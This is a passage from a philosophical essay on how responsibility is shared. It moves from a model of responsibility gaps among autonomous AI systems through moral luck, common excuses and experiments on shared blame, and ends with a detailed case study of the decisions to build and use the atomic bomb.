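They measure an AI system's autonomy by multiplying the fraction of its actions that fall outside human approval by the degree to which its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. Under their assumptions about how such systems behave, no member of a loop can predict the loop's outcome with a probability above 1 minus the lowest autonomy in the loop. If a loop has three members and the lowest autonomy is 0.7, each member's share of the responsibility is at most 0.3. The shares then total at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. In general, a loop of *n* members leaves some responsibility unassigned when its lowest autonomy exceeds 1 − 1/*n*.

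Tibebu and Shemtaga simulated 3,000 invented groups, and the results matched the formula, but they acknowledge that this tests only whether the model is consistent with itself. Their hypothetical hospital has an autonomy of 0.175, far below the threshold of about 0.667, and their hypothetical trading firm is just below it at 0.621.

The theorem depends mostly on its second requirement, which limits a person's share of responsibility for an outcome to the probability they could have given it. This is strange, because foresight normally helps to decide whether someone is to blame for taking a risk, but doesn't reduce the blame in proportion to the risk. Suppose a man working alone knowingly runs a 1 per cent risk of blowing up a factory, and the factory blows up. His share of the responsibility can't be more than 1 per cent, and since nobody else was involved, the other 99 per cent is left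 over. The requirements therefore conflict even when there is no AI system and no loop, so the theorem is weak evidence that autonomous machines create a responsibility gap.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also write that the impossibility "dissolves entirely" if responsibility requires only that the collective had a causal path to the outcome. They don't prove this, and it doesn't seem to follow. The limit on each person's share would still apply, and they assume that anyone with no effect on the outcome couldn't have predicted it either. So the individual shares would still add up to less than 1.

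The group itself would have to take the remaining responsibility to remove the shortfall. Tibebu and Shemtaga propose something similar, assigning responsibility to coalitions, but leave the details to another paper. A hospital might be able to bear this responsibility because it is organised and can change its procedures. A doctor and two programs that merely exchange data can't, and neither can strangers on a train before any of them has spoken.

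### When nobody could have stopped it

The three firms are free of responsibility for the dead fish on the strict definition and fully responsible on another, but the gap is more than a matter of definition. It reflects the fact that no firm could have protected the river alone. A legislator needs to know this, because it means that one firm keeping its waste out is not enough to protect the river. It doesn't follow that nobody is to blame. Each firm could have kept its own waste out of the water, and that is enough to accuse it of something.

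Whether there is a gap also depends on how far back we look. No firm could have saved the fish on the day of the discharge, but a regulator might have limited the river to one discharge permit a year earlier. Whoever wrote the clemency rules could have let the board and the governor each spare the prisoner without the other's agreement, and then both would have been responsible for an execution. An inquiry that finds a gap should therefore ask who set up the procedure and whether they could have foreseen that it would leave everyone powerless.

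For nuclear weapons, this check usually leads to people an inquiry can name, because somebody wrote the launch rules. For the climate, it often doesn't. There may be nobody who is to blame for all of the warming, but a government that licensed a new coalfield last year is still answerable for that coalfield.

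## Weighing the excuses

When an inquiry charges someone with a specific act, they can offer a justification or an excuse. In a justification, they admit the act but deny that it was wrong. In an excuse, they admit that it was wrong but deny that they deserve full blame. The philosopher J. L. Austin drew this distinction in a 1956 lecture, and people often blur it. A minister who says that rivals forced his country to build a weapon may mean that building it was right, in which case he has to point to the good it did. Or he may mean that it was wrong but he couldn't help it, in which case he has to explain why he had no alternative.

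### "Nothing has happened yet"

In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground without exploding. A government weapons engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969 concluded that a single low-voltage switch had kept one of the bombs from causing a catastrophe. Whoever approved such a fragile safety system had no disaster to answer for because the switch worked, but they would have faced a terrible charge for the same decision if it had failed.

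Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel called this problem moral luck in a pair of papers from 1976. In one of Nagel's examples, a lorry driver neglects to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, he will blame himself for the death. If no child appears, he has only a small lapse to regret. Nagel thought that people hold two conflicting convictions, that nobody is to blame for what they can't control and that the driver who kills is more to blame. Williams was more interested in a driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Such a driver feels, and ought to feel, a kind of regret that no bystander does, which Williams called agent-regret and which is different from guilt.

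Suppose two governments run identical programmes, each with a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people. Both knew they could cut the risk to 1 in 1,000 by waiting a year for better safeguards, but neither waited. Suppose also that exactly one programme causes a catastrophe, which has a probability of 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2 per cent.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
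|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths at the start | 1 million | 1 million |
| Expected deaths that waiting would have avoided | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| Actual deaths | 100 million | 0 |

Only the last row differs, and neither government controlled it once the programmes had begun. The difference matters for compensation, since A's government has victims and B's has none, but it doesn't seem to matter for blame. B's leaders knew no more than A's, took no more care, and risked as many lives to save a year, so "nothing has happened" doesn't excuse them. It also follows that A's leaders are no worse than B's, and anyone who wants to imprison A's leaders should want to imprison B's as well.

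In practice nobody knows the odds so exactly, so a catastrophe is some evidence that the risk was high, and years without one are weaker evidence that it was low. An arsenal with a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year has a 45 per cent chance of avoiding one for 80 years. With a risk of 0.1 per cent, the chance is 92 per cent. So 80 years without a catastrophe favour the lower figure by only about two to one. The record is even less informative about the risk of extinction, because nobody would be alive to observe an extinction if it had happened.

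But people do judge by outcomes. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) measured this with students in Zurich, who played in groups of four. One player, the decider, could split 20 points equally, or keep 9, give 9 to a second player and leave the other two with 1 each. One of those two could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from other players. In a version with 132 students, the decider could also leave the choice to a computerised die, which everyone knew had a 40 per cent chance of picking the unfair split. Players took an average of 2.98 points from deciders whose die picked the unfair split and 0.56 from those whose die picked the fair one, even though both had made the same choice at the same odds. People conducting an inquiry after a disaster will probably also be inclined to judge by the outcome.

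The excuse has some force when the risk was acceptable. Everybody who drives to the shops puts other people in danger, and if that were always wrong, nobody could leave home. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that exposing people to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Ordinary driving roughly meets this standard, because most people who face the danger also use the roads. A nuclear arsenal meets it less easily, since people in neutral countries would suffer from a nuclear winter but have no say over the weapons. Defenders of deterrence reply that neutral countries benefit too, because the weapons have prevented another world war. That may be true, but it is a justification rather than an excuse, and it depends on evidence that the weapons kept the peace.

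### "We could not have known"

Jonas argues that ignorance is no longer an excuse because people's knowledge of how to make things has grown faster than their knowledge of the effects. He wants knowledge of the effects to be "commensurate with the causal scale of our action", but admits in the next sentence that it can't be.

If nobody can predict the remote effects of a technology, nobody can have a duty to predict them, and blaming an engineer for failing to do so would be as unfair as blaming a doctor in 1800 for not prescribing penicillin. This objection to Jonas's argument is sound, but it applies only to a duty to predict. People can still carry out a duty to investigate as far as their means allow, and to hold back or go more slowly when they can't rule out a grave danger. Jonas has this duty in mind when he calls ignorance of the ultimate effects a reason for restraint, "the second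 best to the possession of wisdom itself". An engineer who neither investigated nor slowed down failed to do things he could have done.

The phrase about causal scale is also useful, because it makes the duty depend on power. A company that sells millions of tonnes of a chemical has to find out far more about it than a family that buys one refrigerator.

How much ignorance excuses someone depends on what they didn't know. The history of CFCs, the chemicals that governments later agreed to phase out in the Montreal Protocol, is a good test. Chemists working for General Motors developed them around 1928 as refrigerants, to replace gases that had poisoned people in their homes. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break up and release chlorine that destroys ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over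 Antarctica was thinning every spring, far more than anyone had predicted.

A manufacturer in 1950 had a good excuse, because he didn't know about this kind of harm at all. Nobody had measured CFCs in the open air, and they had passed the best available safety tests. A manufacturer in 1980 could truthfully say that nobody had foreseen a hole over Antarctica, but he was ignorant only of the particular outcome, like someone who fires a gun into a crowd without knowing whom he will hit. That doesn't excuse him, because the industry had known for six years that its product might destroy ozone.

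The 1980 manufacturer could still argue that the theory was unproven, as DuPont, the largest producer, did for years before it announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Such uncertainty reduces what someone is obliged to do, but rarely to nothing. Some precautions were easy to take. The United States banned most CFCs in spray cans in 1978, when the evidence was still incomplete, because people could use other deodorants.

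Jonas describes the kind of harm very broadly. He thinks the one thing people can know about the remote effects of technology is their "extremism", by which he means that they concern the condition of the whole planet and what sort of creatures will live on it. This is too coarse to support a charge of blame. Synthetic fertiliser had extreme effects too, including feeding billions of people, and anyone who had held it back in 1910 out of a general fear of the unknown would have done great harm. An accuser should be able to name something more specific that the accused could have learned at the time, such as a mechanism a scientist had described or an earlier accident with a similar machine.

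Some people are ignorant because of an earlier choice. In a 1983 article, the philosopher Holly Smith described a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and blinds it. He would have known the danger if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. He is doing his best when he treats the baby, so the blame has to be for not reading the journal. For a company, the corresponding question is who decided not to commission a test, and why.

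People who plead ignorance will often have preferred not to know. In 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang reported an experiment in which players could find out for free whether the choice that paid them more would hurt somebody else. Many took the money without checking. When people avoid finding out about a harm so that they can keep the benefit, their ignorance is closer to evidence of guilt than to an excuse.

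### "Our rivals left us no choice"

A simple game can help test this excuse. Two states each decide whether to build a new weapon. If both hold back, each gets 6 points. If both build, they have spent money for no advantage and each gets 4. If only one builds, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. Building gains a state 2 points if its rival holds back and 4 if its rival builds. So both build, and each gets 4 instead of 6. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which people usually have in mind when they say a race left them no choice.

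These payoffs leave out the danger of the weapon itself. Suppose each programme might cause a catastrophe in which each state would lose 300 points. If the chance is 1 in 100, each programme lowers each state's expected payoff by 3 points. The table gives one state's payoffs at this risk, a smaller one and a larger one.

| Expected cost of each programme's risk | Both hold back | It builds alone | It holds back alone | Both build | Its best choice |
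|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | −1 | 2 | Build, whatever the rival does |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | −3 | −2 | Do whatever the rival does |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | −5 | −6 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

When the danger is large, "we had no choice" is a false excuse. A second programme would only add to the risk, so the state does better by holding back even if its rival goes ahead. A leader who still offers this excuse has probably underestimated the danger. The real excuse is then ignorance, which has to be judged separately.

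In the middle row the excuse depends on what the state had reason to believe. If *p* is the chance that the rival will hold back, holding back is worth 6*p* − 3(1 − *p*) and building is worth 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is more than one half. A government that built therefore has to explain why it thought its rival was more likely than not to build. Such beliefs can be badly wrong. In the late 1950s many American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By the autumn of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, fewer than the United States.

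The first row is the only one in which the state does better by building no matter what the rival does, and even that row includes only two players. People in other countries also face the danger, and most of them gain nothing if either side wins. The game can explain why building was prudent for a state, but not why the state was entitled to expose the rest of the world to the risk.

Courts have dealt with individuals in a similar position. Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, took part in shooting prisoners from Srebrenica in 1995 after his commander told him he would be shot with them if he refused. In 1997, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges ruled by three votes to two that such a threat is not a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people. But the judges who sentenced him took the threat into account and gave him five years in prison. This seems a reasonable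 model for states. Pressure from a rival can reduce a government's blame for building a weapon without removing it, and should reduce it less when the government faced a loss of influence than when it faced an invasion.

A state may also have helped create the race. English law usually refuses the defence of duress to people who join a violent gang and are then forced to commit a crime, because they could have foreseen the pressure. International law has a similar rule for states that plead necessity. In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea of necessity for abandoning its part of a dam project on the Danube, partly because Hungary had helped bring about the situation.

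This rule would deny the excuse to everybody if applied strictly, since each participant in a race gives the others a reason to continue. The International Law Commission, which drafted the rules on state responsibility, says that a state loses the excuse only if its contribution to the situation was substantial and not merely incidental. It also helps to judge each decision separately. Suppose a state builds the first weapon of its kind when no rival is trying to build one, a rival copies it three years later, and after ten years the first state says that it can't safely disarm alone. That may be true by then and may excuse keeping the weapon, but it doesn't excuse building it, because there was no race at the time. A government that comes to power in the tenth year didn't start the race and has a better claim to the excuse than its predecessors, unless it turns down a workable offer of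 inspections.

States in a race also have options besides building or holding back. Like the fisherman who could have called a meeting, a government can propose a limit, invite inspectors or delay its next test and see whether its rival responds. A government that tried such things and failed can believably say it had no choice.

### "Someone else would have done it"

A person can cause a harm that would have happened without her. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first, she breaks it, even though Billy's would have broken it a moment later. But a person in Suzy's position may still ask why anyone should blame her for an act that made no difference.

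Williams gave the classic example of the argument from replaceability in 1973. George, a chemist with a family to support, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such objection and would push the research along faster. The argument's two premises are that the work will go ahead with or without George and that an act is wrong only if it makes things worse. If both are true, George does nothing wrong by accepting, and he even does some good, because he would work more slowly than the other chemist.

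Williams objected that this reasoning considers only the results of George's choice and gives no special weight to the fact that he would be the one making the weapons. The Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn made a similar point in his Nobel lecture when he said that lies may rule the world, but not through him. Someone who cares only about results will reply that George is keeping his own hands clean at the expense of the people whom the faster chemist's weapons may kill. Those possible deaths do matter, and Williams didn't claim that George must refuse whatever the stakes. But an argument based only on results is hard to reconcile with murder for hire, where the killer is guilty even if his client would otherwise have hired someone else.

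*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) gives two examples of the excuse. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped to hide the losses of the energy company Enron, said that if he had refused, his employers would have found another finance chief, "but that doesn't excuse it". Boris Johnson used the excuse without that qualification in 2016, when he was British foreign secretary and members of parliament wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia because of the war in Yemen. He told them that other Western countries would happily take Britain's place, with less respect for humanitarian law.

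Johnson's justification was that if somebody is going to sell the weapons, it had better be a careful seller. This can be a good argument, but only if the seller really is more careful. In 2019 the English Court of Appeal ruled that the government had licensed these exports unlawfully, because it hadn't tried to assess whether earlier air strikes by the Saudi-led coalition had broken humanitarian law. Similarly, a person who takes a job to do it less harmfully should be able to name something she did differently than her replacement would have.

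The first premise is also weaker than it sounds. When a supplier leaves a market, the others may need time to expand and may charge more, so customers buy somewhat less. If rivals replace 80 of every 100 missiles that a firm refuses to sell, its refusal still keeps 20 off the market. An employer may never find an equally good replacement for a rare specialist, and even a delay of a few months can matter in a race. The excuse is most plausible for people with common skills, whose refusal would change very little, but they tend to bear the least responsibility even without it.

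Another difficulty arises when everybody gives the same excuse. Suppose a laboratory needs one engineer and five could do the job. Each accepts because she expects the others to accept, and she is right only because they all reason this way. Falk and colleagues model this by setting the value of the money on offer at 1 and measuring the moral cost of doing harm on the same scale. A person who is certain that her choice decides the outcome takes the money if her moral cost is 1 or less. If she thinks there is only a 1 in 4 chance that it does, she takes the money if her moral cost is 4 or less. A few people who would do the harm anyway lower everyone else's chance of being decisive. This draws in people with slightly stronger scruples, which lowers the chance again, and so on.

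### Experiments on shared and delegated blame

Psychologists and economists have tested how people behave when others could act in their place. The best-known experiment is in Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They recruited 72 students at New York University, left out two who didn't believe the set-up, and based their main comparison on 52. Each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom about the problems of student life. The other voices were recordings. One speaker said he was prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, choking and asking for help until he was cut off. The students couldn't find out what anybody else was doing.

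| Other people who could apparently hear | Students | Reported it before the voice was cut off | Average time to report | Chance that at least one listener reports it by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column applies Darley and Latané's own formula to their results. If each of five listeners has a 31 per cent chance of reporting the seizure, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 per cent. So although each student was much less likely to help in a larger group, the victim was about as likely to get help by the end. But help came later, since a victim with one listener had about a 50 per cent chance of being helped within 45 seconds and a victim with five had none. The calculation also assumes that one helper is enough. If a problem needs several people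 to act, the drop in each person's chance of helping from 85 to 31 per cent is far more serious.

The students who did nothing weren't indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students had never decided against helping and were still hesitating. Students in the larger groups said the presence of others hadn't affected them, so "I thought somebody else would do it" may often be an explanation people come up with afterwards.

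The basic result has held up fairly well. Barleben and O'Mahony's *Bystander Effect* describes a 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida, in which people on their own helped more often than people in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75 per cent of people on their own helped, compared with less than 53 per cent of those in groups. But the effect also depends on who the other bystanders are. In experiments by Mark Levine and Simon Crowther in 2008, women who saw a man attack a woman were more willing to step in when they were with other women than with men.

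Recent studies of the bystander effect, most of which ask people what they would do in an imagined situation, have had mixed results. In a Spanish study, *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence*, 806 people imagined being the only witness to domestic violence and 752 imagined being one of several. The second group rated a bystander's responsibility slightly lower (5.14 instead of 5.45) but was not significantly less willing to call the police. *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* reports the effect for only two of four ways of helping. *Bystanders’ willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest* reports it for calling for help and for fetching a defibrillator, but not for using one, which few people wanted to do in any case. PsyPost's *Gratitude makes people more helpful, but it doesn’t overcome the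 bystander effect* describes a game in which players gave points away less often as the number of possible givers rose from one to three to five. The players knew that one gift was enough and any others would be wasted, so some of them may have been avoiding waste.

Evidence from security cameras is more hopeful. Richard Philpot and colleagues studied footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and reported in 2019 that at least one bystander had intervened in about nine out of ten. Somebody was more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present. Unlike the students in Darley and Latané's experiment, these bystanders could see the danger and one another.

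People are also punished less for a bad act if they pass the decision to somebody else. In the main version of Bartling and Fischbacher's game, with 144 students, the decider could hand the choice to a second player, who gained just as much from the unfair split. Deciders who chose that split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points in punishment. If they handed over the choice and the second player chose the unfair split, they lost only 1.31, and the second player lost 3.96. Deciders seem to have expected this, since 56 per cent handed over the choice when somebody could punish them, but only 17 per cent did when nobody could. Delegating was also the most profitable option. Among another 96 students who played ten rounds, the share who delegated rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five, and those who punished kept going easier on deciders who delegated.

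Bartling and Fischbacher also cite an experiment by Lucas Coffman in which the intermediary had no real choice. A player could keep $10 that he might have shared with a poorer player, or take the same amount from an intermediary, who then had nothing left to share. Observers punished the player less when he used the intermediary, although the poorer player got nothing either way. So people can shift blame even onto somebody who could not have prevented the harm.

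In Falk and colleagues' experiment, 252 students in Bonn chose between saving a mouse's life and taking €10. Of the 124 who decided alone, 46.0 per cent took the money. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without talking, and if anyone in a group took the money, all eight of its mice died. Among these students, 58.6 per cent took the money, and all the groups' mice died. Students who thought their choice was unlikely to affect the outcome were more willing to kill, but 17.9 per cent of those who believed they had no chance of saving the mice still refused the money. The students learned only afterwards that the mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died without the experiment.

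The team found a similar effect with a donation to a children's cancer charity. Of 121 students who decided alone, 39.7 per cent kept the money, compared with 58.3 per cent of 120 who decided in groups. When the groups played again, knowing that somebody had spoiled the donation the first time, the share who kept the money rose by 12.5 percentage points. In a third version, 240 students decided one after another, and once somebody had destroyed the group's donation, about 95 per cent of those who decided later kept the money.

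The increase from 46.0 to 58.6 per cent is modest and only just statistically significant, although the second experiment makes it more credible. The rule that one person is enough did much more damage. If being in a group had changed nobody's mind, each member would still have had a 54 per cent chance of refusing. The chance of all eight refusing would then have been 0.54⁸, or less than 1 per cent, so almost all the mice would have died anyway. For dangers that any one of several states could unleash, changing the rule, for instance by requiring two people to agree, may therefore help more than persuading everyone to stop making excuses.

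These experiments are a poor guide to how strong the effects are in states and firms. The participants were mostly students, who decided within an hour or so, for small sums, and usually without talking to one another. A government has years to decide, can negotiate with its rivals, and can put a named official in charge, all of which might weaken the effects. It can also act in secret and pass a decision through many more layers, which might strengthen them. The experiments also can't settle whether an excuse is a good one. Students in Zurich took fewer points from people who delegated, but those people may have deserved to lose just as many as if they had decided themselves. The members of an inquiry will probably be inclined to show the same leniency, so they should look especially hard at whoever delegated the decision.

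## A worked case: the atomic bomb, 1939 to 1945

The making of the first atomic bombs is a good test case for these questions, because most of the documents are now public and several participants wrote about their own part. The agent was the United States government, with British help, and not humanity as a whole, since hardly anyone outside the project knew it existed. By the end of 1945 the two bombs had killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It is surprisingly hard to say who inside that government decided on the bombings.

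### Starting and building

A British committee's finding in 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible did more to change American policy than the *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt* (1939), to which people often trace the project. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard drafted the letter because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and the economist Alexander Sachs delivered it on 11 October 1939. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Roosevelt responded by setting up a Uranium Committee and providing $6,000, but he did not yet decide to build a bomb.

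On 9 October 1941 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, and Vice President Henry Wallace reported to Roosevelt on the British and American work, as Bush recalled in *Bush-FDR Letter* (1942). Roosevelt agreed to expand it. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's history of the project, Bush's deputy James Conant told the scientists that December that the new policy was an all-out effort, which could be justified only by the military value of a bomb. *Documents from Restricted Data*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein, reproduces the short note Roosevelt sent Bush the following March to authorise an Army-led project to build the weapons.

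Historians can therefore choose among several dates for the decision to build the bomb, but whichever they choose, Roosevelt and a few advisers made it. Einstein and Szilard also contributed, but much less. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes Einstein as saying later that he would never have lifted a finger "had [he] known that the Germans would not succeed". He couldn't have known that in 1939. German chemists had just discovered nuclear fission, so his fear of a German bomb was reasonable, and he seems to have a good excuse.

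### Carrying on without a German bomb

For many of the scientists, Germany was the whole reason for the project. By the end of 1944 it was clear that the Germans had no bomb, and they surrendered in May 1945. Nobody in authority seems to have called a meeting to ask whether the work should go on. The laboratories and factories already had their orders, and the war with Japan continued.

Some of those in charge had never shared the scientists' reason for building the bomb. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the project, wrote in a report of April 1945 that "the target is and was always expected to be Japan", as Burr's document collection *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005) records. In *Rotblat Account*, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb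 was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Rotblat wrote this down about forty years later, but it fits Groves's testimony in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the start. So people who worked on the bomb believed they were building it against different countries, whether Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union, and a scientist who asked them whether its purpose had lapsed would have got different answers.

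### Choosing cities

Historians' main doubt is whether there was a distinct decision to use the bomb. Malloy (2009), in *Four Days in May*, finds no evidence that any senior American official ever considered whether to use it. They discussed where, when and how to use it. The closest thing to an order is a directive of 25 July 1945 from the acting Army chief of staff, Thomas Handy, to the commander of the strategic air forces. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, approved the directive, which authorized dropping the first bomb on one of four cities after about 3 August, and further bombs as soon as they were ready. President Harry Truman, who had succeeded Roosevelt in April, almost certainly discussed it but didn't sign it.

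By then other people had settled most of the important points:

- **Los Alamos** had been designing a weapon to flatten lightly built structures, of the kind that filled Japanese cities. By December 1944 the head of its ordnance division, William Parsons, was asking only which city should come first.
- **The Target Committee**, made up of Air Force officers and project scientists, met three times in April and May 1945. It rejected an isolated military target, partly because a badly aimed bomb would be wasted on one. On 28 May it chose Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata, and recommended aiming at the centre of the city and ignoring the factories, which were mostly on the outskirts.
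- **Stimson** and the Army chief of staff, George Marshall, rejected these targets two days later. Marshall had suggested starting with something like a naval base and warning civilians to leave industrial areas. Stimson told Groves that on this matter he was "the kingpin", and he kept Kyoto off the list.
- **The Interim Committee**, which Stimson chaired to advise on atomic policy, met on 31 May. Marshall had left by the time it discussed targets. It agreed on Conant's suggestion of a war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses, with no warning.

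On 6 June Stimson took the committee's advice to Truman. He also said that he didn't want the United States to outdo Hitler in atrocities, and that he feared the Air Force would leave no undamaged city on which to demonstrate the bomb's strength. Truman laughed and said he understood.

Secrecy also kept officials from considering the bomb and Japan's surrender terms together, as they should have. On 29 May officials met in Stimson's office to discuss whether Japan might surrender sooner if it could keep its emperor. Stimson favoured offering this eventually, but he postponed the matter. He explained in his diary that everything depended on the bomb, which he couldn't mention in front of some of those present. Two days later the Interim Committee discussed targets for the bomb with no expert on Japan in the room, and didn't ask what terms would end the war.

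### Truman's decision, or lack of one

In Burr's account of the dispute, Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think that Truman made a real choice between forms of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein replies that Truman never questioned the assumption that the bomb would be used. Robert Norris describes the decision as one "not to override previous plans". Wellerstein goes furthest, arguing in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that Truman took no part in the decision. On the other side, an article in American Heritage quotes Truman's diary for 17 June, in which he wrote that he had to decide whether to invade Japan or "bomb and blockade". But that choice was between invasion and conventional bombing, so the entry is weak evidence that he ever weighed whether to use the atomic bomb.

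The president claimed a larger role in the decision than most of these historians give him. In a speech he drafted that December, he said he had made "the most terrible decision a man ever had to make." Groves later told an interviewer that people wrongly imagined a formal paper in which the president ordered the bombing.

The dispute matters less for responsibility than it seems to. Truman could have stopped the bombing as late as 5 August, the day before Hiroshima, whatever the others did, which makes him responsible even under the strict counterfactual definition. He used that power on 10 August, the day after Nagasaki. Groves had reported that another bomb would be ready within about a week, and Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop because the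 thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

What Truman understood is less clear. Wellerstein points out that Truman's first full briefing, on 25 April, lasted no more than 45 minutes and included a 23-page report, and that Truman complained that he didn't like reading papers. On 25 July Truman wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one" and that the victims would be soldiers and sailors, not women and children. Unlike most scholars, Wellerstein takes this at face value. He also doubts that Truman realised two bombs would fall within days of each other. A telegram Stimson showed Truman gave dates for bombs of the tested type, about 6 August and about 24 August, but didn't mention the untested uranium bomb. If Wellerstein is right, nobody made a separate decision to bomb Nagasaki. The standing order covered it, and commanders in the Pacific brought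 the attack forward because they expected bad weather.

### Who could object

The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak in 1944, and around half a million over the whole war. *Life* magazine guessed shortly after Hiroshima that only a few dozen people had known the project's full meaning, and that perhaps a thousand more had known it involved atoms. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women watched dials and turned knobs on machines that separated uranium. They didn't know the work was for a bomb, so they couldn't object to it. One of them, Gladys Owens, remembered a manager telling trainees that he could teach them the job but couldn't tell them what it was for.

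Rotblat did know, and he left. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, describes him as the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed. When Rotblat asked to go, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secret of the bomb. Rotblat could easily disprove the dates of some of the reported conversations, and the chief admitted that the dossier was worthless. But he forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons with anyone, so the official story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944. The project lost one physicist, but because he couldn't explain why he was leaving, the others had no chance to follow his example.

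Rotblat asked some of the scientists why they had stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether the calculations were right. Others expected the bomb to save American lives in Japan, and some feared for their careers. But he thought all of these were a minority, and that most were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

The scientists in Chicago had finished their main work and had more time to think about this. A committee of seven, led by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, reported on 11 June 1945. In the summary given in the Nuclear Museum's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), the committee wrote that America could keep the bomb to itself for a few years at most, and that without international control an arms race was certain. It wanted a demonstration before any attack on a city. Four physicists who advised the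 Interim Committee, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, considered the idea and answered, as quoted by the Nuclear Museum, "We see no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

Szilard then tried to reach the president directly. His first petition, of 3 July, asked Truman not to use the bomb in the present phase of the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed it. He softened it to win more support. The new version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked that the United States not use the bomb unless it had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Seventy people, including Szilard, signed this version on 17 July. They ranged from the physicist Eugene Wigner to research assistants and a technician.

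Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves kept it until August, when Stimson's assistant filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Officials later listed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important", apparently so they could retaliate against them.

It is hard to tell how many scientists agreed with Szilard. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reports a July poll at the Chicago laboratory in which only 23 of 150 people chose to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily. The most popular answer, with 69 votes, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. But some voters may have meant an empty island and others a naval base, and an official who wanted to could read the answer as support for bombing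 Hiroshima.

### How Oppenheimer, Rotblat and Szilard judged themselves

Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Truman in October 1945 that he felt he had blood on his hands, which annoyed the president. In 1947 he said that "the physicists have known sin", but he never said he regretted building the bomb. At his security hearing in 1954 he explained that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it afterwards. His remark about sin is moving, but it blames a whole profession, and physicists who had never worked on weapons resented it. It also leaves out the advice he personally gave.

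Rotblat judged himself more exactly. He had joined the bomb project to deter Hitler, and he left when that reason no longer held. Even so, he wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation, because concepts of morality seem to "get thrown overboard once military action starts".

Szilard was mostly concerned with the responsibility of scientists who stayed silent. In the cover letter he sent with his petition on 4 July, he observed that many people blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, although protest would have been dangerous and probably useless. American scientists, he argued, could speak without such risks and so would have less excuse for silence. He didn't expect the petition to succeed, but he wanted an objection on the record. He slightly underestimated the risks of speaking. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July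 4, 1945* shows that Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser that same day, looking for evidence against Szilard.

### The weather pilot and the philosopher

Claude Eatherly had a much smaller part. On 6 August 1945 he flew a weather plane over Hiroshima about an hour ahead of the bomber and reported that the sky was clear enough to bomb. He dropped nothing and was on his way back when the bomb exploded. After the war he forged cheques, took part in robberies, attempted suicide and spent long periods in a veterans' hospital in Texas. In 1959 the philosopher Günther Anders read about him and wrote to him, and they published their letters as *Burning Conscience*.

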